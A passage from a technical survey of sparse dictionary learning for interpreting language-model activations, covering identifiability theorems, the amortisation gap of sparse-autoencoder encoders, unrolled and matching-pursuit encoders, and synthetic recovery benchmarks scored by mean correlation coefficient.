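(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every code x with at most s nonzeros. In other words, D roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. If this holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, D can't map the difference between two codes with k nonzeros to zero, so the codes are unique. Smaller values of δ also guarantee that L1 minimisation finds them.

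Random Gaussian dictionaries have this property with high probability if d is at least a constant times k·ln(m/k). For 16,384 atoms and k = 80, k·ln(m/k) is about 430, so the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would be enough if the constant were no larger than about 5. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that coherence-based guarantees stop at a k of around √d because of a limit in the proof, not in recovery itself. However, learned atoms are not random, and Valentin and colleagues leave the study of restricted isometry in transformer activations to future work. We therefore don't know whether codes with 80 nonzeros are unique for the dictionaries in these benchmarks.

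### Do the activations determine the dictionary?

When each activation uses two atoms (k = 2) and there is no noise, the atoms can be found geometrically. Each pair of atoms spans a plane, which contains every activation that uses only that pair. Three activations from different pairs would lie in a common plane only by coincidence, so three that do share a plane probably come from the same pair. If one plane comes from atoms 1 and 2 and another from atoms 1 and 3, the planes meet in a line that gives the direction of atom 1.

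Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general uniqueness result. They assume that the true dictionary has a spark greater than 2k, that there is no noise, and that the data include k + 1 activations with random coefficients from every set of k atoms. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every activation with at most k nonzero coefficients must be the true one, up to the order and scaling of its atoms, whichever algorithm found it.

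Aharon and colleagues had already proved uniqueness with the same number of activations, but they assumed that the learned dictionary and its codes met further conditions, including the same spark condition. Hillar and Sommer removed these conditions, which is useful because training doesn't ensure that a learned dictionary meets them.

The number of activations in the theorem is (k + 1) times the number of possible sets of k atoms. This is 135 for ten atoms and k = 2, but about 10⁵⁵ for 4,096 atoms and k = 20. Hillar and Sommer expect the true requirement to be smaller, because computer experiments succeed with less data. The theorem shows that sparsity can determine a dictionary, but it is little help in judging whether 2.6 million activations are enough.

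Hillar and Sommer also warn against judging a dictionary only by whether its atoms have an obvious structure. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used a random matrix to compress image patches to half their dimension, then learned a dictionary for the compressed data. The atoms looked random, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches revealed the usual edge-like patterns. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the atoms of a language model are also directions in a compressed space, and their meaning may likewise be visible only in the inputs that activate them.

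Other theorems need far less data but make stronger assumptions. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, study when the true dictionary and codes are a local minimum of an L1 objective. They consider dictionaries with exactly d atoms, and codes in which each coefficient is independently nonzero with a fixed probability and the nonzero values are Gaussian. If the atoms overlap little enough, a number of activations proportional to d·log d typically suffices. For d = 2,304, d·log d is only about 18,000. A method that starts close to the true dictionary could then find it, but one that starts elsewhere might end up at a different local minimum.

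*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that on the order of d·log d activations are enough to determine the codes for any invertible dictionary with d atoms and random sparse codes. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough. But an invertible dictionary D is much easier to work with than an overcomplete one, because each activation y has exactly one code, D⁻¹y. Neither result applies if a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

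*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2013) proves convergence for a method that, like K-SVD, alternates between codes and atoms when learning an overcomplete dictionary. Valentin and colleagues say that such guarantees need strong assumptions that typically don't hold in practice. According to *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015), alternating methods appear to break down once codes have more than about √d nonzeros. For Gemma-2-2B, √d is 48, below the largest k in the benchmarks, although constant factors could shift this limit. The 2015 paper leaves open why these methods succeed from a random start.

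### How many activations are needed when there is noise?

With noise, no method can recover the atoms exactly from a finite data set. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, derive a lower bound on the error of any method, however much computation it uses. They measure error as the expected squared distance between the true and learned atoms, summed over all atoms, for the least favourable dictionary. With enough activations n, their bound for sparse codes is approximately

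error ≥ m² / (1600·SNR·n),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared length of Dx divided by that of the noise. The bound assumes that every set of k atoms is equally likely and that the nonzero coefficients are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The noise is Gaussian and independent of the codes, and D satisfies a restricted isometry condition. The coefficients don't have to be Gaussian, although Valentin and colleagues describe the result as if they did.

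For a fixed total error, the number of activations must grow with m². Moving from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms therefore requires 16 times as much data, but Valentin and colleagues use 2.6 million activations for both sizes. Because the total error includes more atoms in the larger dictionary, the bound requires only four times as much data to keep each atom as accurate as before.

The bound's constant matters too. With 4,096 atoms, 2.6 million activations and an SNR of 1, the lower bound on the average squared error is only about one millionth per atom. This is far too small to show that the data set is inadequate, and no lower bound could show that it is adequate. Jung and colleagues find a simple method whose error scales in nearly the same way, but only when the atoms lie close to the coordinate axes, every nonzero coefficient is 1 or −1, and each activation's individual entries contain little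 noise.

Jung and colleagues also list earlier results on how much data is needed. The table compares these results with Hillar and Sommer's theorem for 4,096 atoms, d = 2,304 and k = 20, ignoring unknown constants.

| What the activations are needed for | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every atom appears at least once | (m/k)·log m | 1,700 |
| Small total error with noise (necessary) | m² | 17 million |
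| Recovery by clustering, for very sparse codes and low coherence (sufficient) | m²·log m | 140 million |
| A local minimum near the true dictionary, with noise (sufficient) | m³d | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Uniqueness without noise (sufficient) | (k + 1) per set of k atoms | 10⁵⁵ |

The distance between the necessary and the sufficient numbers is so large that theory can't tell us how many activations a real model requires.

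### Which assumptions do activations break?

Most of these theorems assume that features occur in all combinations, or at least independently, but concepts in language don't. A text about poodles is also about dogs, so a model with features for both might never activate "poodle" without "dog". The theorem of Hillar and Sommer then doesn't apply, because many sets of atoms never occur.

Suppose the true dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "poodle", and a poodle gives the activation (s, t), where s and t are the strengths of the two features. If we replace the poodle atom with the tilted atom (0.71, 0.71), we can still rebuild every activation exactly, using the coefficients s − t for "dog" and 1.41t for the tilted atom. The new code never has more nonzeros than the true code, and it has one fewer when s = t. Its L1 norm is also lower whenever t is positive and less than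 about 1.4s. More data wouldn't help, because the tilted atom fits equally well however many poodles we collect.

When s and t are equal, the dog atom is inactive on poodles. Researchers call this feature absorption, where the atom for a specific concept partly replaces the atom for a more general one.

Noise is less of an obstacle in principle, since Jung and colleagues' bound falls as the number of activations grows. But they model whatever the dictionary can't explain as independent Gaussian noise. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and some of this could come from features missing from the dictionary. That part would depend on the input and could consistently favour the wrong atoms, so averaging over more activations wouldn't remove its effect.

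Features also differ greatly in how often they occur. If all 4,096 atoms were equally common, a few thousand activations would probably include each of them. But a feature active on one token in a million would appear only about three times in 2.6 million tokens.

Finally, the theorems usually assume that we know the number of atoms m and the sparsity k. For a real model, we know neither, and k probably varies from one activation to the next. Using a proxy, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated an L0 of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B, which is far too high for any guarantee based on coherence. It could still be compatible with restricted isometry, but since 200·ln(16,384/200) is about 880, the constant would have to be below about 2.6.

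### Can SAE training reach the true dictionary?

An SAE also has to learn an encoder, so training may not find the dictionary even if it is identifiable. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse SAEs and related methods without offsets. They approximate the reconstruction error by summing the SAE's errors when each feature is active alone. If the encoder's pattern of active atoms is held fixed, this approximate error is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder and in the decoder for a fixed encoder. Online dictionary learning has a similar structure.

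The approximation is only useful for very sparse features. Its error can be as large as a constant times the square of the average number of active features. If an activation contains 20 features on average, this bound is too loose to be informative about the true error.

Cui and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in the same extreme case, for SAEs that use the same vectors for encoding and decoding, with no offsets and no L1 penalty. The true directions minimise the reconstruction error when features are so rare that almost every nonzero activation contains just one, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The encoder then gives the active feature the right coefficient, and ReLU removes the negative responses of the others. They also state that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features.

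But uniqueness cannot hold for every ReLU encoder. For example, four features in a plane might point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An SAE with these four atoms rebuilds every activation exactly, and it still does if we rotate all four atoms by 45°. The rotated codes are less sparse, as in the earlier rotation example, so an L1 penalty or a limit of one active atom would rule them out, but requiring only exact reconstruction with a ReLU would not.

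Tang and colleagues observed this kind of failure in synthetic data with four known features. The trained model had an error close to zero, but its encoder and decoder directions didn't match any of the features. Their analysis shows that such solutions exist when there are more atoms than features.

Training can also stop at a solution clearly worse than the best one. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two atoms, only one of which can be active at a time. The encoder activates the first atom with strength 1 for either feature, and the decoder outputs (0.5, 0.5). The second atom is never active. The error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total, while the correct dictionary would have no error.

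No change to the first atom can lower the total, because a single direction can't represent both features any better. The second atom receives no gradient, so training doesn't change it. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum, meaning that changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement. They think it explains why SAE training benefits from resampling, which gives inactive atoms new directions.

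K-SVD can have the same problem, but one round of its repair for rarely used atoms would also fix it here. If the repair replaces the second atom with the data point (1, 0), the next coding step assigns that feature to the second atom, and the next dictionary update moves the first atom to (0, 1).

Tang and colleagues also connect hierarchies, such as dogs and poodles, to partial minima with feature absorption. Their remedy, feature anchoring, fixes some atoms to known directions, and they report that it greatly improved recovery on synthetic data. However, anchoring requires outside knowledge of some features, which unsupervised dictionary learning is meant to do without.

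Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, attribute the lack of identifiability to the SAE objective, which uses one layer's activations in isolation. They prove that data can instead identify the eigenvalues of a linear map describing how functions of the activations change from layer to layer. But they conclude that these eigenvalues are a fingerprint of the model, not a readable list of concepts, so identifying them doesn't replace finding a dictionary.

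At least one theorem, a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that Shi and colleagues cite, guarantees that a variant of the SAE recovers the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Shi and colleagues point out that applying such a theorem to a real network requires evidence that its assumptions hold, or a proof that small violations do little harm. Finding an atom with a recognisable meaning does not establish either of these.

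## What does a sparse autoencoder lose by computing its code in one pass?

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE has to find the right code for each activation. K-SVD and online dictionary learning solve a new optimisation problem for every activation, while an SAE applies one fixed formula to all of them. The resulting loss in code quality is called the amortisation gap, because the computation used to train an encoder is spread over everything it later encodes. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap can't be zero if a network stores more features than it has dimensions and two or more of them can be active at once.

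### The rank argument

The basic SAE encoder is ReLU(Wy + b). Since y = Dx, we can write Wy as Gx, where G = WD. The matrix G has a row and a column for every feature, but its rank is at most d because y has only d dimensions.

Take three features in two dimensions, so that G is a 3 × 3 matrix of rank at most 2. Suppose the encoder has no offsets and correctly recovers every non-negative code with at most two active features:

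- When feature 1 is active alone with strength 1, the first output must be 1. The first entry of G, G₁₁, is therefore 1.
- When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the first output must still be 1. It equals G₁₁ + G₁₂, so G₁₂ is 0.
- The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so G is the identity matrix. But the identity matrix has rank 3, which is a contradiction.

Offsets don't help, because an offset adds the same amount whether feature 1 has strength 1 or 2. The output can therefore match both strengths only if the offset is zero. The same argument holds for any number of features greater than d.

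The encoder is at fault only if some other method could recover the codes. In this example one could, provided that the three features point 120° apart. Every activation then lies between two neighbouring directions, and only one non-negative code with at most two nonzeros produces it. Suppose the encoder uses the correct directions as the rows of W. Each output is then the feature's own strength minus half the strengths of the other two:

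| True code | Outputs before the ReLU | SAE code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

The encoder gives the correct coefficient when only one feature is active. When two equally strong features are active together, it halves both coefficients, and when one is less than half as strong as the other, it misses the weaker one. Doubling W would correct the second row of the table but make the first row wrong.

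### Does the argument cover TopK?

O'Neill and colleagues wrote their proof for ReLU and left TopK SAEs to future work. But the steps above use only the outputs of active features, which TopK passes on unchanged, so a TopK encoder can't get every coefficient exactly right either.

Choosing the right atoms is easier, because TopK only needs the active features to have larger outputs than the inactive ones. In the last row of the table, the two largest outputs, 0.8 and −0.1, belong to the correct features. With k = 2 and no ReLU, TopK would select the right pair, and a least-squares refit would then give the exact strengths, 1 and 0.4.

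This success depends on having almost as many dimensions as features. Suppose exactly k features are active, including an extremely weak one, i, and a strong one, l. For i to outrank an inactive feature j, l must raise the output of i at least as much as that of j. In another activation i and j swap roles, so l must raise both equally. Each feature must therefore shift the outputs of all the others equally, and if a matrix G does this and also ranks the features correctly, its rank is at least m − 1. Three features in two dimensions can meet this rank requirement, but 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions can't, so TopK must select wrong atoms for some activations unless the active features are always close enough in strength.

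### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible sparse code. It doesn't measure how large the errors are or how often they occur on typical activations. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), who assumed random codes or an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary. Under such assumptions, a one-pass encoder can find the active atoms for most activations. This is consistent with the theorem, because the encoder can still fail on some codes.

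The argument also applies only to an encoder that is a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. It does not cover an encoder with a hidden layer, which O'Neill and colleagues also tested, or any method that revises its code in several steps.

### How many dimensions does linear recovery need?

Interpretability researchers could accept small errors. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many dimensions are needed to recover every coefficient to within an error ε. They distinguish the linear representation hypothesis, described earlier, from linear accessibility, which means that the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector, called a probe, returns the feature's strength. Researchers often treat the two as one. An SAE relies on both, because each row of its encoder is a probe.

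On the order of k·ln(m/k) dimensions are enough for nonlinear methods such as L1 minimisation, as with restricted isometry. For linear probes, on the order of k²·ln m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) are necessary.

The k² comes from interference. A probe for one feature also responds slightly to every other active feature, and in the worst case all k contributions have the same sign, so each overlap must stay below about ε/k. In a random dictionary, the largest overlap shrinks only as 1/√d, so making it k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

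The lower bound shows that choosing better probes can't avoid this. Garg and colleagues prove that with too few dimensions, some probe overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces a reading above ε for an absent feature. They also show that adding an offset and an activation function to each probe makes little difference, so the result covers ReLU encoders. It doesn't directly apply to TopK, whose cut-off depends on all the outputs.

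Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and a typical transformer with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. Neither figure is a reliable threshold, because the calculation sets the unknown constants to one and ignores how the linear bound depends on ε. In their synthetic experiments, recovery improved sharply at about twice the dimension given by the nonlinear formula, which would be about 1,840 here.

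The same formulas, again with constants of one, give the following for the 16,384 atoms used with Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions:

| Active features k | Nonlinear recovery | Linear recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 900 |
| 40 | 240 | 2,600 |
| 80 | 430 | 7,800 |

The linear bound has to cover every combination of features, including the few for which all the interference adds up. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, studies a more typical case. The set of active features is fixed and their directions are random, so positive and negative interference mostly cancel. The total then grows with √k instead of k. Without noise, linear recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

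d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

An error below ε = 0.5 is enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one. With δ = 0.01 and a million features, 100 of them active, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. Garg and colleagues use a random construction that covers all combinations of active features at once, which would need about 2.6 million dimensions for the same ε and δ. For 16,384 features, Vompa's formula gives 2,400 dimensions with 20 active and 9,600 with 80 active. The formula is a conservative bound, so fewer dimensions would probably be enough.

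One pass may therefore be enough to identify the active features in Gemma-2-2B when about 20 of them are active with similar strengths. This assumes that the network's feature directions are random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which a trained network may represent by similar directions. The overlap helps a linear probe when the two occur together, but leads to errors on "Christmas in July". A better solver could separate the two features, but the model itself may be unable to use features that only such a solver can find.

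### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

The simplest way to avoid the encoder's errors is to train an SAE as usual and then solve for the codes using its dictionary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this approach in 2024 and called it inference-time optimisation. Their solver, gradient pursuit, picks atoms one at a time, as matching pursuit does. After each pick, it takes a gradient step on the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far, which takes less computation than the full refit in orthogonal matching pursuit.

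Bal's refitting test was a milder version of this idea, since inference-time optimisation can also change which atoms are active.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on the dictionaries of trained SAEs, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code. Neither version can correct the atoms, and on synthetic data neither recovered the features much better than the original encoder. They conclude that the atoms were wrong. Starting from the SAE's code could only have saved time, because the lasso is convex and, when its solution is unique, FISTA converges to it from any starting point. O'Neill and colleagues also tested inference-time optimisation, but they used ordinary gradient steps instead of a pursuit method and note that this may have understated its performance.

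### Unrolled encoders

FISTA without its push in the direction of the last change is called ISTA. One ISTA step can be written as

new x = S(ηDᵀy + (I − ηDᵀD)x),

where S is soft thresholding and η the step size. The term ηDᵀy is the same at every step and has the form of an SAE encoder's matrix product. The other term carries information between atoms. An active atom lowers the outputs of atoms that overlap with it positively and raises those of atoms that overlap negatively.

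In the example with three features 120° apart, η can be 2/3, and every entry of I − ηDᵀD is then 1/3. For the true code (1, 0.4, 0), with non-negative coefficients and no penalty, the steps are:

| Step | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.53, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.11, 0) |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.21, 0) |
| Limit | (1, 0.4, 0) |

The first step misses feature 2, as the one-pass encoder did, because feature 1 pushed feature 2's output slightly below zero. The second step adds back a third of feature 1's coefficient, which is enough to make feature 2's output positive.

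In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun turned a fixed number of these steps into the layers of a neural network, called learned ISTA (LISTA). Training chooses the network's matrices and thresholds, which no longer have to come from D. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA needs 10 to 20 layers to match the quality of codes that FISTA takes more than 100 steps to compute. LISTA is still an amortised method, so its accuracy depends on how closely new activations resemble the training data.

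Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, trained a LISTA-style encoder together with a dictionary on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. Their encoder computes u = Uy + b once, starts from ReLU(u), and then repeats

new x = ReLU(u + Sx),

where S is now a learned matrix. For each batch, FISTA starts from the encoder's predictions and improves them. The decoder learns to reconstruct the images from FISTA's codes, and the encoder learns to predict those codes. An ordinary SAE encoder never sees such target codes and learns only from the reconstruction error and the sparsity rule.

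Evtimova and LeCun also penalise FISTA's codes for moving far from the encoder's predictions. This makes the codes easier for the encoder to learn, but they no longer solve the original problem exactly. To stop the L1 penalty from shrinking the codes, they keep the variance of each coefficient across a batch above a threshold instead of fixing the length of the atoms. FISTA's code for an image therefore depends on the rest of the batch, so the encoder is also useful for computing a code from the image alone.

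Vompa applies unrolling to TopK SAEs. The resulting IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, starts from a TopK code and computes the residual, which is the part of the activation that the code doesn't reconstruct. It then adjusts all the coefficients using the residual's inner products with the atoms, and keeps at most k positive ones. The step sizes are learned in training, while the other matrices come from the dictionary. The number of steps doesn't depend on k, so extra steps can correct the code without adding atoms.

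### Matching-pursuit SAEs

The 2025 matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) of Costa and colleagues also replaces the encoder with matching pursuit during training. Gradient descent improves the atoms by backpropagating the reconstruction error through every matching-pursuit step. MP-SAE thus combines the coding step of DB-KSVD, plain matching pursuit, with the gradient-based dictionary update of an SAE.

A standard encoder computes all its inner products from the original activation, so the same feature can activate two similar atoms. MP-SAE picks one of them and removes the part they share before evaluating the other. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that MP-SAE, like matching pursuit, inflates the first coefficients and cannot drop a wrong atom. FISTA and LISTA can correct both problems.

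Vompa compared TopK, IHT-SAE and MP-SAE on two models. The inputs were pictures of cats and dogs for CLIP, which links images and text, and simple stories for the language model Qwen3-4B. Every SAE had four times as many atoms as dimensions and a limit of 32 active atoms. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The loss increase measures how much worse the model performs when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations.

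| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: loss increase | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

On CLIP, most of the improvement came from the first four steps, and the choice of method mattered less. On Qwen, MP-SAE cut the loss increase by more than half, while 16 steps of IHT made it worse. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large coefficients in the language model. Matching pursuit subtracts the large ones first, so they interfere less with the smaller ones. The large coefficients may also be why the variance explained hardly changes on Qwen, since a few huge components could account for nearly all of it.

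Each method trained its own dictionary, so part of these gains may come from better atoms rather than from closing the amortisation gap. Neither measure in the table tests whether the atoms correspond to true features.

### Building the dictionary from activations

Leask and colleagues' inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA, 2025) also uses matching pursuit to compute the codes, but it builds its dictionary from the activations themselves instead of training the atoms by gradient descent. It adds activations that the existing atoms reconstruct poorly. K-SVD similarly replaces rarely used atoms with poorly reconstructed data points, but it then refines the new atoms.

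Each ITDA atom is made from a single activation, so it is easy to trace to the text it came from. But if that activation contains 20 features, so does the atom. An atom can match a single feature only if that feature dominates some activation in the data, so ITDA is poorly suited to separating features that always occur among many others.

### What each coding step costs

The table gives the number of multiplications needed to code one activation with d = 2,304 and m = 16,384. An encoder pass takes one inner product per atom, or dm multiplications in total.

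| Coding step | Multiplications (millions) | Relative to one encoder pass |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder pass | 38 | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 20, stored DᵀD | 38 | 1.01 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 80, stored DᵀD | 39 | 1.03 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 20, recomputed | 755 | 20 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 80, recomputed | 3,020 | 80 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 1,250 | 33 |
| LISTA, 10 steps after the first | 2,720 | 72 |
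| FISTA, 100 steps | 7,550 | 200 |

Matching pursuit needs only slightly more computation than an encoder pass if the program has stored DᵀD, as DB-KSVD does, because each pick then adds only 16,384 multiplications. But the picks must happen one after another, so the running times can differ by more than the multiplication counts do.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend a similar shortcut for FISTA, which replaces the two matrix products in each step with a single product using an m × m matrix. With dense matrices, this saves multiplications only when m is less than 2d. Here it would increase the multiplications per step from 75 million to 268 million. LISTA has the same problem because its learned matrix is also m × m. IHT-SAE avoids it by using the dictionary instead. Skipping zero coefficients would reduce the number of multiplications in FISTA by an amount that depends on how quickly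 its codes become sparse.

Computing the stored table, DᵀD, takes about 620 billion multiplications, and the program must repeat this whenever the dictionary changes. If the dictionary is finished and encodes millions of activations, this adds negligible computation per activation. DB-KSVD uses batches of 65,536 activations, so computing the table adds about a quarter of an encoder pass per activation. In training an MP-SAE of this size with batches of 1,024, it would add about 16 encoder passes per activation, not counting backpropagation through the picks.

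## Which method recovers more when the true features are known?

Researchers don't know which features produced a real network's activations, so they can't check a learned dictionary directly. In synthetic tests, they choose a dictionary D, draw sparse codes x and compute artificial activations y = Dx. They give each method only the activations, then compare the atoms and codes it returns with the originals. As Shi and colleagues point out, the result holds only for the chosen way of generating data. A method that recovers independent, equally common features may still fail on features that tend to occur together.

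### The mean correlation coefficient

A learned dictionary can list its atoms in any order, so the comparison has to start by matching atoms to features. The usual score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), takes three steps:

1. Across a set of activations, compute the Pearson correlation between the coefficients of each atom and those of each true feature, and ignore its sign.
2. Pair every feature with a different atom so that the total correlation is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly.
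3. Average the correlations of the pairs.

An MCC of 1 means that the codes match the true ones up to order, sign and scale. The pairing rule affects the score, as a case with two features shows:

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Pairing feature 1 with atom 1, its best match, leaves feature 2 with a similarity of 0.1 and gives an average of 0.4. Swapping the atoms raises the average to 0.6, which is the MCC. If both features could be matched to atom 1, the average would be 0.65. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this more lenient rule, comparing each true feature with its nearest atom. Work on K-SVD often counts recovered atoms instead. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015), for example, counts an atom as recovered only if its similarity to a true atom exceeds 0.95. Recovery figures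 from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

Correlation ignores scale, so shrinking all of an atom's coefficients by the same factor doesn't lower the MCC. A low MCC can come from wrong atoms or wrong codes, so researchers also compare the atoms with the true feature directions, usually by cosine similarity.

### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 features in eight dimensions. Exactly three features were active at a time, with coefficients from a standard normal distribution. They compared SAEs with L1 sparse coding and with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which here are encoders with at least one hidden layer. Their three settings differ in how much of the answer the methods receive:

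| Given to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes, as training targets | The widest MLP's MCC is about 0.1 above the SAE's |
| True dictionary | MLPs score nearly 10% above the SAE, and solving for each code scores highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding's codes score over 10% above all others |

When the codes are known, the task is to train an encoder to predict them, so sparse coding isn't included. When the dictionary is known, O'Neill and colleagues solved for each code with gradient steps, starting from the SAE's output.

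Only the setting with neither given resembles work on a real model. There, sparse coding and MLPs also learned atoms that scored about 10% above the SAE's. Solving for new codes with the SAE's own atoms gave about the same MCC as the SAE's encoder, although better coding had clearly helped with the true dictionary.

For this setting, O'Neill and colleagues used 1,024 activations for training and another 1,024 for testing. That is far fewer than the millions that researchers collect from real models, but this problem is also small. Each feature is active in about 192 training activations. Only 560 sets of three features are possible, so the training data should cover about 84% of them, and most test activations contain a combination that also appears in training. The test is therefore a poor measure of how an encoder handles new combinations.

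The signs of the coefficients also put SAEs at a disadvantage. Half of the true coefficients are negative, but a ReLU encoder can't output negative numbers. An SAE with 16 correct atoms that returned every positive coefficient exactly and zero for every negative one would still have an MCC of only about 0.73. Reported scores in this setting are mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, so this limit is low enough to matter.

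O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of features and dimensions, with three or nine features active. Sparse coding beat the SAE in nearly every case, and its lead was larger where there were enough dimensions to make the codes recoverable in theory. It also had a higher MCC at each level of L0.

In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the plain gradient steps of their sparse coding with scikit-learn's dictionary learning routine. Like online dictionary learning, this routine finds codes with a lasso solver based on least-angle regression. On the 16-feature problem, it beat the simple versions of all the methods on reconstruction error and on the MCC of both codes and atoms. Part of its lead over SAEs may come from the negative coefficients it allows by default.

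In another appendix experiment, O'Neill and colleagues kept only the k largest coefficients from the gradient steps. This made the codes sparser but gave poor error and MCC, which they attribute to a learning rate that was too low. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether fixing the number of nonzero coefficients would work better than using a sparsity penalty.

They also repeated the tests with unequal frequencies, using a Zipf distribution, in which a feature's frequency falls in proportion to its rank. Rarer features were weaker as well. The approximate MCCs changed in opposite directions:

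| Setting | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Codes known (MLPs) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dictionary known (highest score) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither known (all methods) | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

Unequal feature frequencies seem to make coding easier, perhaps because the same few features are usually active. But they make the atoms harder to learn, since the rare ones have few examples, and those are weak. Sparse coding still did best when neither the atoms nor the codes were known, but by a smaller margin.

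O'Neill and colleagues' largest run had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active at a time and 500,000 activations. The gap between MLPs and the SAE was slightly larger than in the small problem. This supports their theorem about one-pass encoders, but the run used only the setting with known codes, so it didn't test whether sparse coding learns a better dictionary at that size.

### New combinations of familiar features

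Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when features occur in combinations that were missing from the training data. In a typical experiment, 100 features share 47 dimensions and 10 are active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Because no strength is negative, ReLU encoders are not disadvantaged by their inability to output negative values.

Whenever feature 1 is active in the training data, the other nine active features come from features 2 to 50. In the test data, feature 1 is always active and the other nine come from features 51 to 100. Every feature occurs in training, and only the pairing of feature 1 with features 51 to 100 is new. A classifier must predict from the codes whether the strength of feature 1 exceeds 0.5. During training it can use features 2 to 50 to make this prediction, but this shortcut fails on the test data.

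An encoder can fail on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on two-dimensional activations with three underlying features, combining either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. When they tested the combination of 1 and 3, the SAEs represented the activations with the pairs from training. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units made the codes almost perfect on the training pairs but didn't help with the new one. The advantage MLPs had in O'Neill and colleagues' tests might therefore not carry over to new combinations.

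Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with the true dictionary to find out how much a method could achieve with perfect atoms. They call this the oracle. Its MCC was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations for every size from 50 to 10,000 features. On new combinations, they report an MCC of at least 0.83 and a classification accuracy of about 0.97. The MCC on new combinations is harder to interpret because features 2 to 50 never occur in the test data, so their correlations are undefined. The MCCs below are for familiar combinations unless stated otherwise.

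DL-FISTA, which has to learn the dictionary, did well only on the smaller problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training activations for every problem size, so each feature had fewer examples as the number of features grew. The middle column of the table follows from these numbers.

| Features | Average uses of each feature in training | Result for DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | more accurate than a linear probe |
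| 100 | 500 | more accurate than a linear probe, atoms' cosine above 0.9 |
| 500 | 100 | more accurate than a linear probe |
| 1,000 | 50 | borderline |
| 5,000 | 10 | atoms' cosine about 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 5 | MCC about 0.3 |

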